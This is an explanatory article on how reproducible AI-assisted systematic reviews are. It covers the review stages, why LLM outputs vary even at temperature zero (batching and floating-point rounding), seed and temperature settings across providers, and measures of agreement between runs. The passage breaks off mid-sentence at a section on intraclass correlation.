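# Reproducibility of AI-assisted literature reviews and evidence synthesis

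## What makes an evidence review reproducible, and where do AI tools enter?

In a systematic review, reviewers gather all the research that bears on one question, judge how much to trust each study and combine the results. They fix the method before they begin and record each step so that other people can repeat the process and see whether they reach the same answer. Such reviews inform clinical guidelines, as well as education and environmental policy. The broader term "evidence synthesis" also covers related methods, such as maps that show which studies exist without combining their results.

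Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026) report in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* that a systematic review typically takes more than 67 weeks and can cost up to about US$141,000. The earliest health reviews they found that used AI tools date from 2013. Since 2023, reviewers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Repeating a review that relies on an LLM may therefore give different results.

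### One review, stage by stage

Suppose a team wants to know whether melatonin helps night-shift nurses sleep longer during the day.

Before searching for studies, the team writes a protocol that sets out the question, the kinds of study that count (for example, randomised trials in nurses who work nights), the outcome (minutes of daytime sleep) and the planned statistics. A second team needs the dated protocol to tell which rules the first team chose in advance and which it chose after seeing the results. Teams now use LLMs to propose review questions and draft protocols. Cochrane, which publishes the best-known library of health reviews, points its authors to the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidance, which requires a person to check all such output before using it.

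Next the team turns the question into search strings, such as "melatonin AND (night shift OR shift work)", and runs them in several bibliographic databases. Each hit is a record containing the title, abstract and bibliographic details of one paper. Say 900 records remain after the team removes duplicates. To check the search, a second team needs the exact string for each database, the date of the search and, because databases keep growing, the exported file of records. Reviewers often report less than this. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, found that 197 of 308 reviews that had searched Google or Google Scholar by keyword included only minimal details, such as the search terms or the date, even though both engines adjust their rankings over time.

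LLMs suggest search terms and translate search strings from one database's syntax into another's. Newer agents such as Undermind and Elicit take a question in plain language, then write and run the searches themselves. RAISE guidance allows these agents for getting a first sense of a literature but not for the formal search.

Screening means deciding which records meet the eligibility criteria. Two people normally do it independently, first on titles and abstracts and then on the full text of the records that remain. Here 40 papers pass the first stage and three trials pass the second. To repeat the screening, a second team needs the criteria, the decision on each of the 900 records and the reason for every exclusion at full text. A wrongly excluded trial is hard to notice later because it never appears in any table. A screening run's recall is the share of truly eligible studies it keeps.

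Software helps with screening in two ways. With programs like ASReview, reviewers label a batch of records, the program moves records similar to the relevant ones up the queue, and the cycle repeats until the team reaches a stopping rule, such as a set number of irrelevant records in a row. With an LLM, reviewers put the eligibility criteria in a prompt (a written instruction), and the model returns a decision on each record. To follow how records were screened with a ranking program, a second team needs the stopping rule and the labels, especially the early ones, which can affect the ranking. If an LLM was used, the team needs the prompt, model version, settings and decisions.

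The team then extracts data, which means copying defined facts from each trial into a table:

| Trial | Extra sleep with melatonin (minutes) | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 10 |

To reproduce the data extraction, a second team needs the table of figures and their standard errors, which express how uncertain each figure is. The team also needs the passage each number came from and the rule for choosing when a paper offers several candidates, such as sleep after one week and after four. LLMs can now fill in the table from a full paper. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial on meta-analysis, lists omitted outcomes and invented numbers among LLMs' errors. *From review to synthesis*, a step-by-step methods guide, describes one arrangement in which a reviewer works with an AI tool and a second reviewer cross-checks what they extract.

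A risk-of-bias rating is a structured judgement of how far a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. For trial A, reviewers might ask whether the nurses knew which pill they were taking and whether many dropped out. Two competent people can answer such questions differently, so a second team needs the reasons for each rating as well as the rating itself. RobotReviewer, a program built for this task, gives a preliminary appraisal of randomised trials, and some reviewers have prompted ChatGPT with a standard appraisal checklist. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a 2026 presentation of the RAISE guidance, Thomas and Hair ask reviewers who use AI for screening, extraction or quality assessment to test the tool within their own review. When AI is used to draft text or translate search strings, they ask that a person check the output.

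Pooling, or meta-analysis, combines the three results into one. The simplest method weights each trial by one divided by its squared standard error, so that precise trials count for more. The weights here are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, a ratio of 1 to 4 to 1, so the pooled estimate is (30 + 4 × 12 + 15) / 6 = 15.5 minutes of extra sleep, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.5 to 23.5. This method assumes that melatonin has the same true effect in all three trials. A common alternative, the random-effects model, lets the true effect vary between trials and gives 16.5 minutes from the same data. A second team therefore needs the data, the name of the statistical model and preferably the analysis code. Conventional statistical software handles this stage well. General-purpose LLMs can also do the arithmetic, but according to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*,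 a page from a company that sells review software, the RAISE position is that reviewers should not have an LLM combine results across studies and should document any analysis code that AI wrote.

The last step is the written conclusion, such as that melatonin adds about 15 minutes of sleep, based on three trials of uneven quality. A second team needs to be able to trace each sentence back to a number or a rating. Authors declare using AI for writing more often than for any other task. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, sampled 188 reviews with a formal statement on AI use. In 173 of them, the authors had used the tools only for writing tasks such as proofreading, and in only two did they publish their prompts. Polishing a sentence has little effect on the evidence behind it. Deep research agents,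 by contrast, cover the whole process from question to conclusion, planning their own web searches, processing the results and writing a cited report.

### How widely reviewers use the tools

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) found 65 distinct AI tools and another 25 open-source models or algorithms in 222 evaluation studies. Its database search ended in February 2025, so the number of tools has probably grown. When Cochrane invited developers to put tools forward for a trial in late 2025, it received 48 submissions and chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

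It is harder to say how many reviews use these tools, because the counts depend on what authors disclose. Scotti and colleagues examined 2,271 reviews from 2017 to 2024 in three outlets with relatively strict methods: Cochrane's database, *Campbell Systematic Reviews* and *Environmental Evidence*. About 5% reported using machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples), nearly always for screening. In 2024 the share was 12.1%. Another 36.9% of that year's reviews used software with optional machine learning but didn't say whether it was switched on. Some of those teams may have finished screening before the feature existed, because Scotti and colleagues classified each program by what it could do in the year the review was published. The true figure for 2024 is therefore between about 12% and 49%, assuming that authors who reported no such software used none.

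Abogunrin and colleagues started from the other end and collected 111 health reviews, published up to September 2025, whose authors did report using AI. They counted 134 separate uses:

| Stage | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract screening | 88 |
| Data extraction | 21 |
| Search strategy | 10 |
| Risk-of-bias rating | 5 |
| Full-text screening | 4 |
| Supplementary searches | 3 |
| Synthesis | 3 |

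People took part at every stage of these reviews, and no tool ran fully autonomously. ASReview was the most common tool, used in 24 reviews, while eight used OpenAI's models. Researchers evaluating the tools had already turned more to OpenAI's GPT models, which they tested in 70 of the 222 evaluations that Harasgama and colleagues gathered. Reviews take so long to finish that published ones are a year or more behind current practice, so all these figures reflect earlier practice.

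### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

Authors in this field often use "reproducibility" to mean several things. The study protocol *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for three comparisons: between repeated runs of one model, between different models, and between AI and human reviewers. A run is one complete execution of a task by an AI tool on a given set of inputs. It helps to distinguish three properties.

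- Repeatability is how closely results match when the same system performs the same task again under the same settings.
- Reproducibility is how closely results match when someone else follows the reported method, possibly at another time or with another version of the tool.
- Accuracy is how often a result matches a reference answer.

A tool can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose ten of 100 records are eligible, and the tool correctly rejects the 90 ineligible records on each of two runs. The first run keeps eligible studies 1 to 5 and misses 6 to 10, while the second keeps 6 to 10 and misses 1 to 5. Each run is 95% accurate, and the two runs agree on 90 records. Yet the two lists of included studies have nothing in common, and a second team may well get a third list.

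A tool that makes the same wrong selection of papers every time its owners run it is perfectly repeatable. But if the owners publish their review without the prompt, a second team has to write its own and may end up with quite different papers.

Reproducibility without repeatability is unusual, because variation between runs normally affects what a second team gets. It can happen when the reported method compensates for that variation, for example by running the tool twenty times and keeping every record that any run kept. Single runs would differ, but both teams could still finish with the same 30 records and miss the same six eligible studies. Repeatability here describes one run and reproducibility describes the whole procedure, so a figure for either means little unless readers know which unit it refers to.

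Accuracy is also hard to measure because the reference answer usually comes from human reviewers, who make mistakes too. In *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) address the same problem in marking language learners' work. They treat agreement with human raters as necessary but insufficient, because a model can match the raters' scores while relying on surface cues such as text length.

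### Four changes that look alike

Any of four changes may explain why two sets of AI results differ. Alghamdi and Alghizzi likewise list repeated runs, prompts and model versions as separate sources of inconsistency.

| Change | In the melatonin review | What stays the same | What a difference may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running again | The team submits the 900 records a second time | Prompt, model version, settings, tool | Randomness inside the system |
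| Rewording the prompt | "Keep trials in night workers" becomes "Reject trials without night workers" | Model version, settings, tool | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Changing the model version | The vendor replaces the model behind the same product name | Prompt, tool | An effect of the update |
| Changing the tool | The team moves from ChatGPT to ASReview | Question, eligibility criteria, records | Differences in how the tools work |

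Only the first row measures repeatability, and its result is the baseline for the others. If rewording the prompt changes eight decisions and rerunning the old prompt also changes eight, the team has no evidence that the new wording made a difference.

In practice, these changes happen together. Someone who reruns a review after a year is probably using a new model version and may not know it. Covidence, one of the most popular screening platforms, gained machine-learning features in 2022, so "we screened in Covidence" describes different software before and after that year. This is why Jay and colleagues want authors to disclose the tool, its version or date, the stages where they used it, the prompts and settings, and the human checks. Without those details, a second team cannot hold one factor constant while varying another.

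### Re-execution and reconstruction

One of the two ways to check an AI tool's work is re-execution, which means running the tool again to see whether it returns the same output. For the extraction stage of the melatonin review, a second team would give the same model the three papers and the same prompt, then check whether it returns 30, 12 and 15. The team would need access to that model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

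Reconstruction means recomputing the review's results from the saved AI outputs without running the tool. The second team opens the file of 900 screening decisions and confirms that they lead to the three included trials. It then applies the weights to the extraction table and checks whether the result is 15.5 minutes. The attempt fails if the original team saved only its final table, or if someone corrected a number by hand without noting it.

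A review can pass both reconstruction and re-execution and still be wrong. Suppose the paper on trial B gives a difference of 2 minutes, but the LLM returned 12. Reconstruction yields the published 15.5 minutes because the arithmetic follows from the table. Re-execution may also return 12 if the model repeats its error. Only someone who opens the paper will find the 2, which changes the pooled estimate to 8.8 minutes. Saved outputs make that comparison possible even after the model is no longer available, since they preserve the number to check. A failed re-execution doesn't show which run was wrong. If the second run returns 2, the published estimate needs correcting if the paper also gives 2, but if the paper gives 12, the new run is wrong and the review stands.

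## Why does the same model answer the same request differently, and can a fixed seed stop it?

For each new token, an LLM computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Two runs can differ because the pick is random or because the scores vary slightly between runs. A fixed seed makes the random draw repeatable but doesn't stop the scores from varying.

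### How temperature works

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability, and a high temperature does the opposite.

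Suppose a model is screening a record for the melatonin review and is about to generate the token that gives its decision. "Include" scores 2, "exclude" scores 1, and every other token scores too low to matter.

| Temperature | Chance of "include" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% in theory |

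A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software treats it as a special case and takes the token with the highest score. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

### Why temperature zero still varies

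The same request often returns different text even when the software always takes the top token, which should make the output identical. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside an LLM in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) is so large that rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1.

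*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more realistic example. They took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. An LLM adds up long lists of numbers to produce each score, so a different order can slightly change the score.

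The usual explanation for why numbers would be added in a different order between two identical requests is that graphics processors (GPUs) split the work among many cores running at once, and the numbers are added in whatever order the cores finish. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the article of the same title, Willison (2025) admits to having believed this "like many others".

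He and colleagues argue that it is mostly wrong to attribute the different answers to GPU cores adding numbers in whatever order they arrive. They ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, with many cores working at once, and every result matched to the last bit. Adding numbers in order of arrival requires an operation called an atomic add, and the computation that turns a prompt into scores typically contains none. Programmers can instead give each core a whole sum, or split a long sum into parts and combine them in a set order.

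Horace He and colleagues trace the varying answers to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the size of this batch affects how the software divides the work. When the batch is large, each core can compute a complete sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them, which changes the order of addition and can change the rounded result. They demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results should have been mathematically equal but differed, although each stayed the same every time the script ran.

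A server can thus be deterministic, returning exactly the same results for the same batch of requests, and still be unpredictable for a reviewer, who controls only one request in the batch. The rest of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Servers that run on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

In the article's main experiment, He and colleagues tested both the explanation and a fix. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with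 "New York City".

They then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When it has to split a sum of 1,000 items, for example, it always uses three blocks of 256 and one of 232. Standard code might use four blocks of 250 in one batch and a different number of blocks in another. With the new code, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the batching explanation, since random finishing times would still have produced differences.

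Batch-invariant code is slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise it. The delay would hardly matter to a review team screening a few thousand records, but a company serving millions of users would need many more processors to keep up.

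The count of 80 texts overstates the problem for reviewers, though, because texts that differ in wording can agree on every fact. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, for example, since Queens is part of New York City. A screening decision has only two possible values and may stay the same when its explanation changes.

### How a rounding difference changes a decision

At temperature zero, only the ranking of the scores matters. Suppose "include" scores 2.0003 and "exclude" scores 2.0001. If a different batch size lowers the first score by 0.0003, "exclude" ranks first and the record is dropped from the review. The same change would not alter the decision on the earlier record, whose scores were 2 and 1.

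Rounding therefore matters mainly for borderline records, such as a trial in nurses who rotate between day and night shifts. Random sampling can also change the decision on clearer records. At temperature 1, a model that gives a record a 95% chance of inclusion will still exclude it on one run in 20, on average.

Long answers make both kinds of variation more likely to show. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and two candidates may be nearly tied at any token along the way. Once one token differs, the model computes everything after it from a different text. Suppose the chance of a switch is one in 10,000 at each token. A one-word verdict would change about once in 10,000 runs, but over 2,000 tokens of reasoning the chance of at least one switch is about 18%. In a Microsoft guide to reproducible output, stories generated from one prompt with ordinary random sampling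 share some elements but diverge more as they go on.

Two different lines of reasoning can still reach the same verdict, and how often they do depends partly on how the prompt combines the steps. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, had models judge each paper on four criteria (population, intervention and comparator, outcome, and study design) and write a short self-check on each before answering. One "False" was enough to exclude the paper. Under this rule, a paper that clearly meets three criteria can still be included in one run and excluded in another if the model is almost equally likely to judge the fourth met or unmet.

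### What a seed fixes

A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting point. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

For the record with a 73% chance of inclusion, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "include" if it falls below 0.73. If the seed produces 0.60 at that point, every run with that seed includes the record. If rounding moves the threshold from 0.7311 to 0.7310, the decision changes only if the draw falls between those two values. A seed can therefore remove most of the variation from sampling even on a server with changing batches, although a long answer requires many draws and some may fall within such narrow ranges. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so a seed has no effect.

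Other sources of variation lie outside its control:

- **Computed probabilities.** These still shift with the batch size.
- **Hardware and software.** The same calculation can give a different result on another GPU or another version of the program, as Thinking Machines point out.
- **Model version.** The same draws applied to a different model's probabilities select different tokens. A fixed model name is no protection, since Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash in October 2026.
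- **Live search results.** If a deep research agent finds a new page on its second run, the model is working from a different input.

A team can get identical outputs by running an open-weight model itself, provided it keeps the model file, hardware and software unchanged, uses the same seed if the temperature is above zero, and either holds the batch size constant or uses batch-invariant code. He and colleagues note that outputs from vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving open-weight models, could vary at temperature zero even on a user's own hardware. They published their batch-invariant code with an example that runs vLLM in a deterministic mode.

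### Which settings commercial providers still offer

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and described a companion field, system_fingerprint, which contains a code identifying the configuration of OpenAI's servers. A user who gets a different answer can check this code to see whether the configuration has changed.

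OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for that interface, now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, which means that they remain for now but developers should stop relying on them. Users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting.

The major providers' documentation in late 2026 gives this picture:

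| Provider | Temperature | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Listed, from 0 to 2, but support depends on the model | Deprecated, with no guarantee of identical output |
| Google | Deprecated in July 2026 | Best effort, with no guarantee of identical output |
| Anthropic | Omit for Claude Fable 5.2; some values cause an error | Not among the model's listed baseline settings |

The row for OpenAI combines models that accept different settings. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on the company's forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature when the user turns reasoning off. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers, warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature.

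Anthropic's top models are similarly restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, as they already had to for Claude Fable 5.1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only temperature users may set for that earlier model. This setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and users cannot lower it to zero. Reasoning is also always on in both models, so users cannot ask for a verdict without reasoning before it.

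Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite models accept a temperature setting but ignore it, according to Google's developer documentation. A review team could set the temperature to zero, receive no error and report the setting in its methods section, although it had no effect. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests, but its list of settings to remove doesn't include the seed.

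It is uncertain how much a fixed seed helps with Google's models. Google Cloud has promised only that the model "makes a best effort" to repeat its response. In *The Gemini API is exhibiting non-deterministic behavior*, a user of Google's developer forum reported different outputs from identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the seed fixed at 42 and the temperature at 0.1. The user called this a breach of the interface's "core contract".

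Google Cloud recommends replacing the old settings with explicit task rules in the model's standing instructions "to maximize determinism". This could help with borderline records. For example, the rule "include trials in which at least half the shifts were at night" would more clearly separate the scores for a trial of nurses on rotating shifts. But it would also change the eligibility criteria, so the reviewers would have to treat it as a methodological decision and record it in the protocol.

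OpenAI's interface still lets users request log probabilities from models that support them, which may be more useful to reviewers than the seed. These show how likely each of up to 20 candidate tokens was at each position. A team could use them to find records on which "include" and "exclude" were nearly tied and send those records to a person. If the model reasons before it answers, however, the final token can look certain even though the reasoning might easily have gone another way.

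### Seeded and unseeded models on five reviews

Looareesuwan and colleagues tested repeatability on data from five reviews, with between 485 and 3,966 records each, on subjects ranging from hernia surgery to heart-failure drugs. They compared three models' selections with those of human reviewers. They ran two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on their own workstation with fixed seeds, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's servers without a seed. They ran each model three times with the same prompts.

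Llama and Qwen made identical decisions on all three runs of every review, while Gemini's decisions varied slightly. The table gives Gemini's results for full-text selection, with the number of eligible papers calculated from the recall that Looareesuwan and colleagues report.

| Review | Papers assessed | Papers kept, lowest to highest run | Eligible papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia prevention | 117 | 43–44 | 18 of 18 |
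| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 316 | 64–65 | 19 of 21 |
| Osteoporosis treatments | 131 | 78–82 | 39–41 of 44 |
| Statin intensity | 135 | 47–50 | 25–27 of 30 |
| Cost of heart-failure drugs | 127 | 82–85 | 68 of 68 |

In three of the reviews, judging by the totals, the runs differed only in how many ineligible papers a person would have to weed out. In the osteoporosis and statin reviews, Gemini's best run found two more eligible papers than its worst. These ranges may understate the differences between runs, because two runs that each keep 80 papers may not keep the same 80.

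The perfect repeatability of Llama and Qwen could have come from their seeds, as Looareesuwan and colleagues conclude, or from the machine they ran on. The team had that workstation to itself, while Gemini shared Google's servers with other users. If the workstation handled one paper at a time, which would fit its pace of two to four minutes per paper, the batch size never changed. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run Llama on the same workstation without a seed, and Gemini with one.

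The second of those runs may have been possible. Looareesuwan and colleagues state that Gemini did not support a seed, but a user in the Google forum thread *Hyperparameters for GenAI* posted code that sets one for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. The same user reported consistent results through Vertex AI but "wildly varying results" through another Google interface, with what the user described as an identical model and settings. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a methods section should name the interface as well as the model. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, so nobody can now test either claim on the original model.

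Higher repeatability also didn't mean higher accuracy. In the statin review, Qwen found 20 of the 30 eligible papers at the full-text stage and missed the same ten on every run. Gemini's results varied between runs, but its worst run found 25. A team that chose between these two models by repeatability alone would have picked Qwen and missed at least five more eligible papers than with Gemini.

### One draw, repeated

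Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 60% chance of including each of 100 borderline records. A run with seed 42 keeps about 60 of them, and repeating it on a fully deterministic system keeps the same ones. A run with seed 43 also keeps about 60, but only about 36 of those are on the first list. There is no reason to expect seed 42's list to be better. A team that repeats only seed 42 would see perfect agreement between runs and have no sign that the model could easily have decided differently on any of these 100 records.

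Temperature zero hides uncertainty in a similar way. A record with a 51% probability of inclusion under the model is included on every deterministic run, and so is a record with a 99% probability. A reader can't tell the two apart from the saved decisions alone.

Fixed outputs let a programmer reproduce an error and find its cause. They also make it easier for a team to test a change to its prompt, because reruns no longer add other differences. Even a trivial edit, however, can change the answer for a record if the model's possible answers were almost equally likely.

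That sensitivity to wording is the larger concern for a review. Two careful teams might phrase the night-work criterion differently, and a trial of nurses on rotating shifts might meet one version but not the other. A fixed seed would make each team's result repeatable but would not make the two results agree.

Looareesuwan and colleagues went through four versions of their screening prompt before settling on the final wording, and refined it for each review using five example papers, two eligible and three ineligible. They then adapted it for full-text selection and used the finished version in all three runs. If they had chosen five other examples, they might have ended up with a different prompt. The agreement among Llama's three runs doesn't show how many papers that prompt would have kept.

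## How is agreement between runs measured?

Suppose an LLM screens 1,000 records twice with the same prompt and settings. Each run keeps 50 records, but only 30 are on both lists.

| | Run 2 keeps | Run 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 keeps | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Run 1 rejects | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Common measures put the agreement between these two runs anywhere from 0.43 to 0.96.

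### Five figures for the same two runs

In the formulas below, a is the number of records that both runs keep (30), b and c are the numbers that only one run keeps (20 each), d is the number that both reject (930), and n is the total.

Raw agreement is the share of records on which the runs make the same decision:

(a + d) / n = 960 / 1,000 = 96%

Most of that comes from the 930 rejected records. Positive agreement leaves them out:

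2a / (2a + b + c) = 60 / 100 = 60%

In other words, if one run keeps a record, there is a 60% chance that the other keeps it too. Jaccard similarity divides the shared records by all the records that either run kept:

a / (a + b + c) = 30 / 70 = 0.43

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that Jaccard similarity equals P / (2 − P), where P is positive agreement, so either measure can be calculated from the other. The two therefore always rank a pair of tools in the same order, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the overlap.

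Chance-corrected measures ask how far the runs exceed the agreement that chance would produce. They share one form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each run picked its 50 records at random. Both runs would then keep a given record with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and reject it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree with probability 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret through disagreement. Here the runs disagree on 4% of records, which is 42% of the 9.5% expected by chance.

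Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that raters guess on only some items, so a formula that treats every decision as a guess overstates chance agreement. Nobody can observe which decisions were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of records kept. The estimate is 1 when raters keep half the records and falls to 0 when they keep all or none. Since a guess produces agreement half the time, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), or 0.095 here. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is therefore (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.96.

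### Why the figures differ when few records are relevant

The next table compares the example with two other pairs of runs on 1,000 records.

| Records kept by each run | Shared | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 50 | 30 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.96 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% | 0 |

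In each of the first two rows, the runs disagree on 40 records and raw agreement is the same. The disagreement changes little of a list with 500 entries but much of a list with 50. In the third row, the runs have no included study in common, yet AC1 is still 0.89.

Gwet designed AC1 for data on which kappa seems too low. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 have a trait and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94% and AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. That value is misleading as a measure of how often the raters give the same answer, but fair as a measure of whether they can pick out the few people without the trait, because they never agreed that anyone lacked it.

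Screening is closer to the second case, since the review needs the rare records. Two runs that each picked 50 records at random would have an AC1 of about 0.90. Kappa values above 0.8 are labelled "almost perfect" on a common scale, but Geijer, Båth and Wessman consider that scale inappropriate for AC1 (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, 2025). They also warn against comparing kappa values between studies, because kappa depends on how common each answer is.

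The best measure depends on what the reader wants to know. A team can use raw agreement to work out how many conflicting decisions it would have to settle, which is 40 in the example. Positive agreement or Jaccard similarity shows whether a second run would select the same studies. Kappa shows whether the runs agree more than random selections of the same size would. AC1 estimates agreement assuming that only some decisions were guesses, so it needs to be reported with positive agreement or Jaccard similarity when few records are relevant.

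Some of these measures are undefined when all the decisions are the same. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) describes a model that rejected all 4,496 records it classified, including 172 relevant ones, and was still 96% accurate. If two runs both did this, raw agreement would be 100% and AC1 would be 1, but kappa, positive agreement and Jaccard similarity would all be zero divided by zero. If a team publishes the four counts, readers can see when this has happened and calculate whichever measure they prefer.

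### More than two runs

With three or more runs, agreement can mean that all of them match or that an average pair does. If each run independently keeps a record with probability p, all k runs agree with this probability:

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.9, the results are:

| Runs | All runs agree | An average pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |

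The model is equally stable in every row. A third definition of agreement is the share of runs that match the most common result. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) applies this definition to complete logs of an agent's actions. For this record, the share would approach 90% over many runs.

Agreement rates from different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. Suppose all five runs of tool A make the same keep-or-reject decision on 75% of records, and both runs of tool B do so on 80%. If tool A is equally consistent on every record, two of its runs would agree about 89% of the time, so A is the more stable tool. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) avoids this confusion by including the number of runs in the name of its measure, TAR@N, the total agreement rate over N runs.

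With three runs and two possible answers, the rate at which pairs of runs disagree is exactly two-thirds of the rate at which the three runs don't all match, because two of the three pairs disagree whenever there is a mismatch. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which AI agents judged whether a variable predicts stock returns, reports both figures. For one model, Terra, all three runs matched on 70% of samples, and pairs of runs disagreed 20% of the time. An author could truthfully report either 70% agreement among all three runs or 80% agreement between pairs.

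With more than two runs, readers need to know how the votes split. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model made 12,180 yes-or-no grading decisions four times. Pairs of runs agreed on 98.39% of decisions, and all four agreed on 97.07%. Another 2.09% split three to one, and 0.84% split two to two. If every decision had been equally unstable, the same pairwise agreement would have produced two-to-two splits on only about 0.04% of decisions. The actual rate was about 20 times higher, so the instability was concentrated in a small number of hard cases. A reviewer could send these cases to a person, which would help much less if the instability were spread evenly.

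Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement across several runs. It uses average pairwise agreement and assumes that all runs include records at the same underlying rate. This assumption suits reruns of one model, since the runs have no systematic differences in how they rate records. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as Vanbelle and colleagues note.

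### Ordered ratings and numbers

A risk-of-bias rating may be "low", "some concerns" or "high". A change from low to high is more serious than a change of one step, but Fleiss' kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa does not:

1 − (weighted disagreement observed / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A match has a weight of 0. With linear weights, a one-step difference counts as 1 and a two-step difference as 2; with quadratic weights, they count as 1 and 4. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

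For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from real differences between items:

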